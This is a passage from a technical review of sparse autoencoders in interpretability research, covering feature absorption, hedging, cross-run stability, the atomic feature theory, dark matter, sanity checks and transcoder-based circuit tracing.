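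Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. According to Shi and colleagues, the average rate reached about 35% of the words whose first letter a linear probe could identify. The rate depends on hand-chosen thresholds and covers only the spelling task, though the method probably misses milder cases. Absorption is a concern for anyone who wants a latent to detect every instance of, say, deception, because reading the texts that activate the latent doesn't reveal the instances it missed.

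### Too few latents, or too few active

If a dictionary has room for only one latent to cover "starts with S" (direction s) and "short" (direction t), reconstruction error is lower when the latent mixes the two features, even though it would ideally represent one and ignore the other. Suppose 10% of the tokens in an artificial text are "short" and 30% are other S words, such as "sand". A latent that points exactly along s leaves an average error of 0.10. Turning it about 17° towards t lowers the average error to 0.07, because the improvement on "short" outweighs the small added error on the other S words.

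Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call this mixing "hedging" in *Feature Hedging*. It requires only that the features be correlated. If two features tend to exclude each other, the latent mixes in a negative amount of the missing one. Widening a dictionary tends to reduce hedging but worsen absorption, and narrowing it tends to do the opposite.

To look for hedging in real dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained dictionaries and continued training. If the old latents had mixed in features that the dictionary lacked room to represent separately, they should lose those parts once the new latents represented them. The old latents did change in this way, by more than a comparison with random directions would explain. The effect was much larger in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but persisted at 65,536. In one test, a single added latent responded to stylesheets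 in web pages, and the old latent that changed most responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that often introduces a stylesheet.

So an old latent may change as a dictionary grows because it is becoming more accurate. However, Shi and colleagues note that a latent that merges correlated features is correct if the network itself merged them, as it may have done. Toy models merge correlated features when they have too few dimensions to represent them separately.

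Allowing the wrong number of active latents does similar damage. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes artificial data with an average of 11 active features. A dictionary with 11 active latents learned the features exactly. One with 5 mixed correlated features together, which degraded every latent. With 18, some latents were mixtures but many were still correct. Nobody knows the right number for a language model, but Shi and colleagues report that the team that ran this experiment thinks many common dictionaries allow too few.

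### What a wider dictionary adds

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) say that a true set of units should be unique and complete, and that its members should not break down into smaller parts. To test completeness, they trained eight dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. They then moved latents from wider dictionaries into narrower ones, a method they call stitching.

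When they compared the two narrowest dictionaries, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the wider one had no close match (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in the narrower one. One of these latents responds to the phrase "make sure". Adding all 657 to the narrower dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%. The narrower dictionary was therefore missing information, as we would expect if wider dictionaries find more of the true features.

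The remaining latents mostly duplicated information that the narrower dictionary already had, so adding them usually increased the error. Leask and colleagues had to replace the older counterparts with them instead. Some resembled several old latents, which suggested that the wider dictionary had combined those. In Smith's example of coloured shapes, a "blue square" latent is worth learning because only one latent is then active instead of two.

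To test whether latents can be broken into smaller parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second, smaller dictionary on the directions of the first one's latents. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 entries and described each of the 49,152 latents using about four entries. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the correct latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also closely resembled the latents of a 3,072-latent dictionary trained directly on the activations.

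This is good evidence that many latents in wide dictionaries are compounds, but weaker evidence that no true set of features exists. If the network had separate features for Einstein, scientists and words starting with E, absorption would put all three directions into the Einstein latent, and the meta-SAE would recover the two absorbed ones. The meta-SAE explained only about 55% of the variation in the latents' directions, so the rest could include something specific to Einstein. Shi and colleagues add that the method examines only directions and does not test how the parts behave on real activations. Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist, and advise choosing the width that works best for each task.

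### Two runs with different random seeds

A unique set of features should reappear across training runs as well as across widths. When Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of the same width, 94% of latents had a close match in the other dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found far less agreement. They trained pairs of dictionaries on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then paired up the latents to maximize total similarity, and counted a latent as shared only if its encoder and decoder directions both had a similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner.

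Two runs shared 42% of about 33,000 latents for an MLP layer of Pythia 160M, and 30% of about 131,000 for one in Llama 3 8B. With nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a given run still appeared in no other. Some unshared latents were still interpretable. One that responded to articles and similar words in legal text had an explanation that scored 0.91 out of 1, while the latent paired with it in the other run responded to punctuation.

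The stricter test explains some of the gap between 94% and 42%, but the dictionaries' design also matters. Leask and colleagues used ReLU dictionaries, and Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU dictionaries agreed with each other more than TopK ones did, even with similar numbers of active latents. Longer training increased agreement, while more latents or more active latents reduced it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that dictionaries seem to diverge with scale.

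Dictionaries can share a smaller fraction of their latents but a larger number overall. The Pythia dictionaries had about 14,000 latents in common and the Llama dictionaries about 39,000, though a fair comparison would need dictionaries trained on the same model. In the Pythia runs, the most frequently active latents tended to appear in every run and the least active in only one, with many exceptions.

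In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each latent is to reappear in another run. The stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text, but as a group they covered much the same low-dimensional spaces in every run.

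Two runs can agree on a space without agreeing on any direction in it. Suppose one run uses the three axes of a three-dimensional space and the other uses

(2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3

These are also perpendicular and have length 1, and they span the same space. But each has a similarity of only 0.67 with its closest axis, so none of them would count as shared at a threshold of 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in artificial data, where dictionaries recovered the right space but learned different latents within it.

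Dictionaries can also agree because they started from the same point. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind that every dictionary in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed, which may explain why another team found good matches between layers. Similarly, Shi and colleagues report that Archetypal SAE's reported stability came from a fixed starting point shared by all runs. When the runs started independently, its design gave no advantage in the setting tested.

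### The atomic theory

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) makes the best recent case for one true set of features. It postulates that every activation vector is exactly a sum of at most K directions from a fixed dictionary, each with a positive strength, and that no combination of up to 2K directions comes close to cancelling out. This is a precise form of the linear representation hypothesis. The paper calls these features atoms.

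Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness theorem compares dictionaries of the same size. Peng and colleagues allow the size to vary and prove that if the atoms occur in rich enough combinations, no other dictionary can describe every vector exactly with fewer than K active entries. A smaller dictionary would need at least 2K active entries for some vectors.

This seems to rule out the dictionary of coloured shapes, which uses one latent where the atoms need two. But the example doesn't contradict the theorem, which requires the strengths of features to vary independently. A single "blue square" latent has a fixed mix of "blue" and "square", so it can't describe both a strong blue with a faint square and the reverse. If both features are only on or off, the theorem doesn't apply, and the combined latents may do better. Whether the theorem applies to real features therefore depends largely on how their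 strengths vary, which nobody knows.

Real dictionaries are probably smaller than the true set and never exact. Peng and colleagues handle this with what they call the recovery principle. Suppose a dictionary of m latents uses the right number of active latents and has an error within a constant factor of the best possible. It then recovers every atom whose frequency p satisfies

p ≥ C × (total frequency of all atoms after the m most common)

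where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m. As m grows, the total on the right shrinks and the dictionary recovers more of the common atoms. The guarantee also requires that any two atoms sometimes occur apart, although a second theorem covers certain hierarchies.

The guarantee is quite weak. If the i-th most common atom appears with frequency proportional to 1/i², the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows only as the square root of the dictionary's size. Ignoring the constant, that is 64 atoms for a dictionary of 4,096 and about 360 for one of 131,072. Dictionaries recovered a much larger share in simulations, and Peng and colleagues think stronger theorems are possible.

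They tested three predictions of the theory on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector for use in tasks such as search. They trained TopK dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on vectors from 90 million texts.

- **Latents should persist as dictionaries grow.** About 70% of the latent directions in the dictionaries of 4,096 had a match in all five larger ones. When the researchers matched latents by when they fire, the share was 60% for the Gemini model and 66% for the other.
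- **Dictionaries trained on different data should share latents.** Pairs of dictionaries trained on different collections of text had 26–59% of their directions in common. With principal components, the share was at most 15% and usually close to zero.
- **Large dictionaries should recover broad and narrow features together.** Peng and colleagues used three hierarchies with known answers: first letters of words, places and species. On average, recovery was best at every level in the two widest dictionaries.

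The third prediction implies that a broad latent lost to splitting should return in a wide enough dictionary. For text that starts with "a", it did. The table gives the share of cases, by opening letters, in which the Gemini model's main "a" latent fired:

| Latents in the dictionary | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
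| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

The middle dictionary had separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as", which had absorbed the "a" direction. The widest dictionary had both the broad "a" latent and the narrow ones.

Peng and colleagues explain this by comparing impure latents to molecules made of atoms. Suppose a network has atoms for "pet", "dog" and "cat". With one latent, the best choice is hedging, where "pet" has a little of "dog" and "cat" mixed in. With two, the best choices are "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no latent fires for pets in general. With three, each atom can have its own latent. They found a similar mixture in a real latent that responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films. The widest dictionary had separate latents for these three topics.

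### Can both sets of results be right?

Much of the conflict disappears if common features settle before rare ones. Peng and colleagues followed the latents of a fairly small dictionary into larger dictionaries and found that frequent latents were more likely to persist. Paulo and Belrose counted all the latents of wide dictionaries, most of which are probably rare. A wide dictionary could therefore contain a stable set of common features even if most of its latents change from run to run. The new latents that Leask and colleagues found also fit the theory, and the compounds they found could be molecules.

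The findings on the number of active latents are harder to reconcile. Peng and colleagues raised this number from 32 in their smallest dictionaries to 128 in the largest. When they also used 128 in the small dictionaries, the "a" latent no longer disappeared and returned, so they suspect that splitting comes mainly from allowing too few active latents. The GPT-2 dictionaries of Leask and colleagues had only about 35 to 44 active latents at every width, which might explain their compounds. But Paulo and Belrose found that more active latents made runs agree less, which the theory doesn't obviously predict. This could happen if their dictionaries already had more active latents than the layer had active features.

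Peng and colleagues also used the latents of their widest dictionary as stand-ins for atoms when they broke down the narrower ones. This shows that narrow dictionaries mix what a wide one separates. They trained nothing wider, so they couldn't test whether the latents of their widest dictionary would break down further too.

We also don't know whether the results carry over to models that generate text. Peng and colleagues tested only embeddings, and name residual streams as a natural next step. An embedding summarises a text, so it mostly has to record what the text is about. A residual stream also has to carry whatever the model needs to choose the next token, such as grammar or the number of characters in the line. Paulo and Belrose's results come from generative models and are less encouraging, though they changed the random seed and not the width. A fair test would vary both seed and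 width on the same layer of a language model, and repeat the comparison for different numbers of active latents.

### Tests with known features

With artificial data, researchers can check latents against the true features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) presents a benchmark with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 features active at a time on average. Some features are far more common than others, and many are correlated. About two thirds belong to hierarchies in which a narrow feature can occur only with its parent, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Every activation vector is a sum of feature directions plus a constant, so the linear representation hypothesis holds by construction.

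None of the five designs Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested was perfect, which is a serious problem for the designs because real networks are unlikely to be easier. But the recommended dictionary has 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because they think dictionaries for language models are also too narrow. Some hedging is therefore almost unavoidable, and the result doesn't show what would happen in a dictionary wide enough for every feature.

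The benchmark also shows that dictionaries with better reconstruction can have worse latents. Matching pursuit, the iterative encoder that did best in Vompa's comparison, reconstructed the artificial activations well without learning the true features. It seems to have used the overlaps between features to reduce its error. Nested "Matryoshka" dictionaries reconstructed the activations poorly but had the best latents.

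A nested dictionary has to reconstruct each activation several times, first with a small group of latents and then with larger and larger groups. This discourages absorption. Suppose the first group contains the "starts with S" latent but not the one for "short". If the "starts with S" latent doesn't fire on "short", the group misses all of the activation s + t, and the squared error is 2. If it fires, the group misses only t, and the error is 1.

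The small groups are narrow dictionaries, though, so they hedge more. Chanin and colleagues tried to balance the two problems by changing the small groups' weight in the loss. In a toy example with one broad feature and three narrow ones, giving the small group a quarter of the usual weight made the errors almost cancel. On Gemma 2 2B, a milder adjustment beat both ordinary and standard nested dictionaries on several measures, but no single setting removed both problems. Shi and colleagues add that nesting imposes a hierarchy on the dictionary, so finding a hierarchy in the dictionary doesn't show that the network has one.

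### When extra latents only trace a curve

All these comparisons are harder to interpret if some features are shapes, such as circles. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) confirms in a toy experiment that adding latents around a circle can slightly lower a dictionary's loss.

A wide dictionary might therefore use its extra latents on common shapes before it reaches rare features. Suppose a circular feature of radius 1 is active on 10% of tokens, and only one latent may represent it at a time. Going from 8 to 16 latents cuts the average error on the circle from 0.050 to 0.013, which reduces the error per token by about 0.0005 for each added latent. A latent for a separate feature of strength 1 that is active on one token in 10,000 reduces it by only 0.0001. Adding latents to the circle therefore lowers the error more, although they reveal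 nothing new about what the network represents. Going from 16 to 32 reduces the error by only about 0.00006 for each added latent, so at that point a latent for the rare feature lowers it more. Shapes with more dimensions would take many more latents to reach that point.

Such a dictionary could also pass a test of persistence. With 16 latents evenly spaced on a circle, any latent from a narrower dictionary is within 11.25° of a new one, so their similarity is at least 0.98. At the threshold of 0.7, every old latent would count as kept, even if all of them had split. A test that matches latents by activity is harder to pass, because a latent that fires on only a quarter of the cases where an old one fired has a correlation of about 0.5 with it. The 60% and 66% figures are therefore better evidence for atoms than the 70% figure for directions.

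Peng and colleagues argue that the atomic theory can accommodate shapes, since separate features that tend to occur together can produce one. They found small sets of latents that traced dates and colours. To tell the two accounts apart, one could look at the latents that cover a known shape as the dictionary grows. If the latents are atoms, their number should level off and each should keep covering the same part of the shape. If they only approximate a curve, each should cover a narrower part as the dictionary grows, for as long as adding latents still lowers the training loss.

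## Whether the network uses what a dictionary finds

A latent could reappear in every dictionary, at every width, and still play no part in what the network does. Text has regularities of its own, and a dictionary can pick them up from the activations whether or not later layers read them. So it helps to separate four claims of increasing strength. Take a latent that seems to stand for "Texas":

1. **The property is readable.** Some decoder can tell from the activations whether the text is about Texas.
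2. **The latent tracks it.** The latent is active when the text is about Texas and silent otherwise.
3. **Changing the latent changes behaviour as predicted.** If we switch it off, the model stops naming Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas.
4. **The network's own computation runs through it.** The model normally gets from Dallas to Austin by way of whatever this latent represents.

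Shi and colleagues use a finer, six-level scale, which also distinguishes finding a feature's direction from finding a substitute that preserves the model's behaviour.

None of these claims guarantees the next. A dictionary can contain the right direction without having a latent that tracks the feature. In a toy experiment that Shi and colleagues describe, 22 known features had a close match among a dictionary's directions, but in a badly trained dictionary up to 17 of the matching latents did not activate when their feature was present. The step from the third claim to the fourth is the hardest. Suppose a latent's direction is 0.8 times "Texas" plus 0.6 times "say a capital". Pushing the activations along it could change the answer through the "say a capital" part, even if the network never uses the "Texas" part.

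### Running the model on the reconstruction

The usual first test replaces the activation vector at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, lets the rest of the model run, and measures how much the loss rises. Many papers report the result as

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with reconstruction − original loss) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

where "zeros" means that researchers set the whole activation vector to zero. By this measure, the 16-million-latent dictionary that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 scores 98.2%.

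That nearly perfect result comes from a comparison with a model whose residual stream has been set to zero. Zeroing the stream erases almost everything the model has computed about the text, so even a poor reconstruction looks good beside it. Gao and colleagues prefer to measure how much compute it would take to train a model to the same loss as the one running on the reconstruction. For GPT-4 running on their reconstruction, that amount was 10% of its pretraining compute.

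Both figures can be right. Suppose zeroing the stream raises the loss by 11, and a model trained with a tenth of the compute has a loss 0.2 higher than the original. A dictionary that raises the loss by 0.2 then recovers 1 − 0.2/11 = 98.2% of the loss but loses the benefit of nine tenths of the training compute. I think the second figure is more useful, because much of what a strong model can do and a weak one can't shows up in the last few tenths of loss. However, it doesn't mean that the dictionary missed 90% of the features, and it takes a lot of compute to calculate because it requires a series of smaller models for comparison. Some researchers replace the stream with its average activation vector instead of zeros. This baseline is less extreme, but scores with different baselines aren't comparable.

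The GPT-4 figure dates from 2024, and later training methods may do better. One approach trains the dictionary on the model's output as well as its activations. Shi and colleagues report that, in one experiment, a dictionary trained this way raised the loss less than 45% as much as an ordinary SAE with the same number of active latents. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) describes a version that needs less compute, a brief fine-tuning step at the end of training, which also reduces the rise significantly. The closest thing to a newer compute figure comes from parameter decomposition, where the decomposed model did about as well as the original model had 12% of the way through training. But that model was tiny and had every layer decomposed, while GPT-4 had a reconstruction at only one layer.

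Training on the output also changes how a dictionary uses its latents. In the first of those experiments, an ordinary SAE used 593 latents for a cluster around one direction in which the activations varied a lot, while the output-trained SAE used two. Changing the activations along that direction had almost no effect on the model's output after the first token. However, dictionaries trained only on the output learned different latents in different runs, and with their reconstructions the computation followed different paths from the original model's. A low loss is therefore evidence that the reconstruction is a good substitute, but not that the model computes in the same way.

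### Dark matter

Researchers call the part of the activations that a dictionary fails to reconstruct its dark matter. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied it in open dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the share of variance that a dictionary of n latents leaves unexplained roughly follows

0.186 + 2.708 / n^0.317

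This gives 31% for 16,000 latents and 22% for a million. About 19% would remain no matter how wide the dictionary became, but that floor is an extrapolation, like the one for GPT-4.

To find out what the SAE's error contains, Engels and colleagues tried to predict it from the original activation vector with a linear map. This should work well if the dictionary only lacks some features. Suppose three features lie along three perpendicular axes and the dictionary has latents for only the first two. The error is then the third coordinate, which a linear map can compute exactly. Errors that the SAE introduces, for example when a latent narrowly misses its threshold, don't depend on the activations in such a simple way.

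The linear map predicted the error with an R² of between 0.15 and 0.72, depending on the dictionary. Wider dictionaries had less of this predictable error, as they should if they were learning features that narrower ones had missed. But in the middle layers examined most closely, the unpredictable part stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew, with the number of active latents held fixed. New SAEs trained on this part reconstructed it worse than SAEs trained on the predictable part, and their latents were harder to interpret. The unpredictable part also raised the model's loss in proportion to its size.

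A slower, iterative encoder reduced the unpredictable error only slightly, so the amortisation gap probably explains little of it. Wide dictionaries also did badly on mostly the same tokens as narrow ones. The error therefore looks more like the result of something that sparse dictionaries handle badly, such as dense or curved structure, than of many rare features that more latents would capture, though the experiments don't identify the cause.

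The share of variance a dictionary explains also doesn't measure how much the missing part matters. Shi and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment that used the J-lens to split a model's vectors for various concepts into two parts. One part combined at most 16 J-lens directions and typically held 6–7% of the variance. When the researchers swapped this part for another concept's, that concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest of the vector did this in only 5%. So a dictionary that explains 80% of the variance could contain everything that affects an answer, or very little of it.

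### Dictionaries for random networks

A test of dictionary quality that measures what a network has learned should give a poor score to a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average and spread. A language model then explained each latent and used the explanation to judge whether highlighted tokens activated the latent.

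In the larger models, latents from the random networks scored about as well as latents from the trained ones, and measures of reconstruction were often similar. But the scores fell to near chance in a control that gave every token a fresh random vector each time it appeared. A high score therefore indicates that a latent responds consistently to something in the text, which can also happen in a random network. The same word always enters such a network as the same vector, and random layers may preserve much of the sparse structure of language.

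Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens activate each latent, and this did distinguish trained networks from random ones. Latents in deeper layers of the trained networks responded to a wider variety of tokens, while most latents in the random networks responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth. A latent for "Texas" that fires on "Dallas", "Houston" and "the Lone Star State" is therefore better evidence of learning than one that fires only on the word "Texas", even if both are equally easy to explain.

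Chess gives a clearer result because the right answers are known. Shi and colleagues describe dictionaries trained on a transformer that had learned to predict chess moves. The board could be reconstructed from latents that reliably indicated particular facts about it, with a score of 0.85 out of 1, compared with 0.01 for a random transformer of the same design. But in an early layer where probes found little knowledge of the board, dictionaries still scored 0.52 because many pieces were on their starting squares. The score fell to 0.01 when the researchers left those squares out.

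### Dictionaries with random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised part of the dictionary instead. In one version, they fixed the decoder directions at random values. In another, they let each direction move but required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. In the third, they fixed the encoder and trained the decoder. These are the results for a dictionary of 73,728 latents for Gemma 2 2B, with about 160 active per token:

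| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Probing measures how accurately a classifier can detect a property, such as the sentiment of a text, from the best one or five latents. Guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing changes latent values and checks whether only the intended fact changes. For example, after values are copied from "Tokyo" to "Paris", the model should output Japan as the country Paris is in, but still output French as the language spoken there. On automated interpretability, the dictionary kept near its random start scored 0.88, and the fully trained one scored 0.90.

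The second row is the most striking, but the rule allows more learning than it may seem to. A direction made of 0.8 times its random start plus 0.6 times any perpendicular direction satisfies it, so each latent can still lean substantially towards a real feature. The encoder could also learn when each latent should fire. Korznikov and colleagues tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which leaves at most 0.31 for the learned part, and causal editing fell only to 0.68. With completely random directions it fell to 0.55. The scores therefore don't require accurate directions, but this doesn't show that SAEs learn nothing. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs.

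Explained variance was the only measure that significantly favoured the fully trained dictionary in all 30 comparisons. Single-latent probing did so in 21 and causal editing in 20. But a dictionary can explain a lot of variance without finding the right features. In artificial data with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, three of four SAE designs explained around 71% of the variance but found only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common.

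This artificial test may be unusually hard. Sparse recovery needs roughly k log(n/k) dimensions, which is about 102 here, slightly more than the test has. The task was still possible, though. When every feature was equally common, the TopK design found 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK explained about two thirds of the variance but found three of the 3,200 features.

These controls most weaken automated interpretability and single-latent probing as evidence that a dictionary has found real features. The causal editing test is also weak evidence, particularly since every dictionary scored close to 0.5 on it in the other two layers tested. Some more specialised scores are also flawed. Shi and colleagues describe an audit in which a dictionary made of true features with exact strengths ranked below 11 of 35 trained dictionaries on a test of removing misleading correlations.

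Tests tied to a specific task work better. Shi and colleagues describe one that uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 should complete with "Mary". Researchers tried to reproduce the effect of changing the names by editing only a few latents. Trained dictionaries did much better at this than one with a frozen random decoder.

### Latents with predicted effects

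The best evidence for the third claim comes from interventions whose result would be surprising if the interpretation were wrong. If the latent for "short" absorbed the "starts with S" feature, as it seemed to, switching it off should damage the model's ability to spell the word. Shi and colleagues report that switching it off lowered the model's score for the correct first letter by more than 6, relative to the average for other letters, while no other latent had an effect as large as 0.5. The effect disappeared when they removed the "starts with S" part from the latent's direction. Someone who had read only the texts that activate this latent would have had no reason to predict these results.

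Marks and colleagues also connected latents into circuits. They found that about 100 latents in Pythia-70M accounted for most of the model's behaviour on a verb-agreement task, while 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. Arora and colleagues later showed that much of that kind of advantage came from measuring neurons in the wrong place. The circuits that Marks and colleagues interpreted were smaller and had a faithfulness of only 0.21. Performance collapsed when they removed the SAEs' errors from the residual stream, so the circuit depended heavily on these unexplained errors.

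### Circuits built from transcoders

An SAE describes the activations before and after an MLP layer, but the layer between them is still a tangle of neurons. How much one latent affects another through it depends on what else is active. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, avoid this by replacing the MLP layer with a transcoder. A latent in one transcoder then affects a latent in a later one by

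(activation of the first latent) × (overlap between its output direction and the second latent's input weights)

The first latent adds its activation times the overlap to the second latent's input, so an activation of 3 and an overlap of 0.5 add 1.5. The activation varies with the text, but the overlap is fixed, so researchers can read it from the weights once. The overlap can also be pure interference between unrelated features. This calculation covers only the direct path through the residual stream, and it doesn't show whether the second latent passes its threshold.

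Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as SAEs. They also used transcoders to study how GPT-2 chooses a later year to complete a date range. But researchers at Google DeepMind found that transcoders were worse than SAEs in all six layers they compared in Gemma 2 2B. The results may differ because each team tuned its preferred method better.

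Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) extended the idea with a cross-layer transcoder. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. A feature that persists through seven layers can then be represented by one latent instead of seven.

### Replacement models and their errors

A full replacement model, one of two ways to put transcoders into a model described in Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, uses the transcoders' outputs in place of all the MLP outputs. Each layer then receives slightly wrong inputs from the layers before it, and the errors build up. According to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a summary of the Anthropic work, the largest version matched the original model's most likely next token on 50% of prompts. In an 18-layer model, a 4% chance of spoiling the answer at each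 layer would be enough to reduce agreement to about that level, if the layers failed independently.

A local replacement model adds back what the transcoder misses on a given prompt. If an MLP layer outputs (5, 1) on some token and the transcoder gives (4, 1.5), the error term is (1, −0.5). Researchers add this term to the transcoder's output and fix the attention patterns at their values on the same prompt. The local model then reproduces the original exactly, but this isn't evidence that the transcoder is good, because adding the error term would correct even a useless one. The error terms also stay fixed when researchers change a latent, although the real MLP layer's output might have changed.

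The next step is to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how the input tokens, latents and error terms influence each other and the output. The method in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) calculates how strongly each node's input depends on every earlier node's output. It keeps the 7,500 most influential latents, then prunes the graph until a person can read it.

The error terms show up as nodes that nobody can interpret, so we can measure how much of the influence passes through them. Shi and colleagues give figures for two sets of transcoders with ten million latents each:

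| | One transcoder per layer | Cross-layer transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Share of each step's input that avoids error nodes | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Average number of steps from input to output | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Share of whole paths that avoid error nodes | 0.37 | 0.61 |

The last row follows quite closely from the first two, since 0.78 to the power 3.7 is 0.40 and 0.80 to the power 2.3 is 0.60. The cross-layer transcoder is hardly better at any single step. It does better overall because its paths are shorter, so there are fewer steps where an error can occur.

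Shorter paths are an improvement only if the network uses them. A cross-layer transcoder could have a "Dallas" latent write "Austin" directly into a late layer, even though the network computes "Texas" first. The output would be right, and the sparsity penalty would favour this shortcut because it uses one fewer latent. The graph would support the third claim for "Dallas" but be wrong about the fourth.

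Interventions can catch such mistakes. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen recount that Anthropic followed up with ten investigations of Claude 3.5 Haiku that combined attribution graphs with experiments on the model, covering behaviours such as multi-step reasoning and planning. Other groups have since rebuilt the method for open models, including Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. This work is probably the strongest evidence that networks use something close to what dictionaries find, but it covers selected cases. Anthropic's researchers estimated that the graphs satisfactorily explained about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

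### What a decisive test would need

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network partly as being able to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, from knowledge of its mechanisms. A test of the fourth claim should therefore start with a prediction that could fail. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) points to a good example, a study of rhyme planning by Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen. They counted a model as planning a word only if it represented the word before writing it and that representation affected what it wrote.

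The test also needs a fair baseline, because the choice of baseline can change the result. Engels and colleagues recount that SAE errors seemed to harm models more than random changes of the same size. The difference vanished when other researchers instead used changes that pointed from one real activation vector towards another. Random changes apparently have little effect on language models, so they are an easy baseline to beat. Neurons are a harder baseline, because intervening on small groups of them can also redirect a model's reasoning.

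Finally, the changes should keep latents within the range that ordinary text produces. Setting a latent to ten times its usual maximum may show only how the model reacts to activations that don't normally occur, which is the problem with many steering experiments.

For the Dallas question, researchers could set the "Texas" and "California" latents to the values they have on a prompt about Oakland. They would record beforehand that the answer should change to Sacramento, and how much each later latent should change. They would run the test in the original model, where whatever the dictionary misses can still respond, and on hundreds of questions chosen in advance. They would then repeat the swap while holding the later latents at their original values. If the computation runs through those latents, the answer should return to Austin. Running the same experiment with an equal number of neurons,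 and with random combinations of real activation differences, would show whether the dictionary had found anything that simpler units miss.
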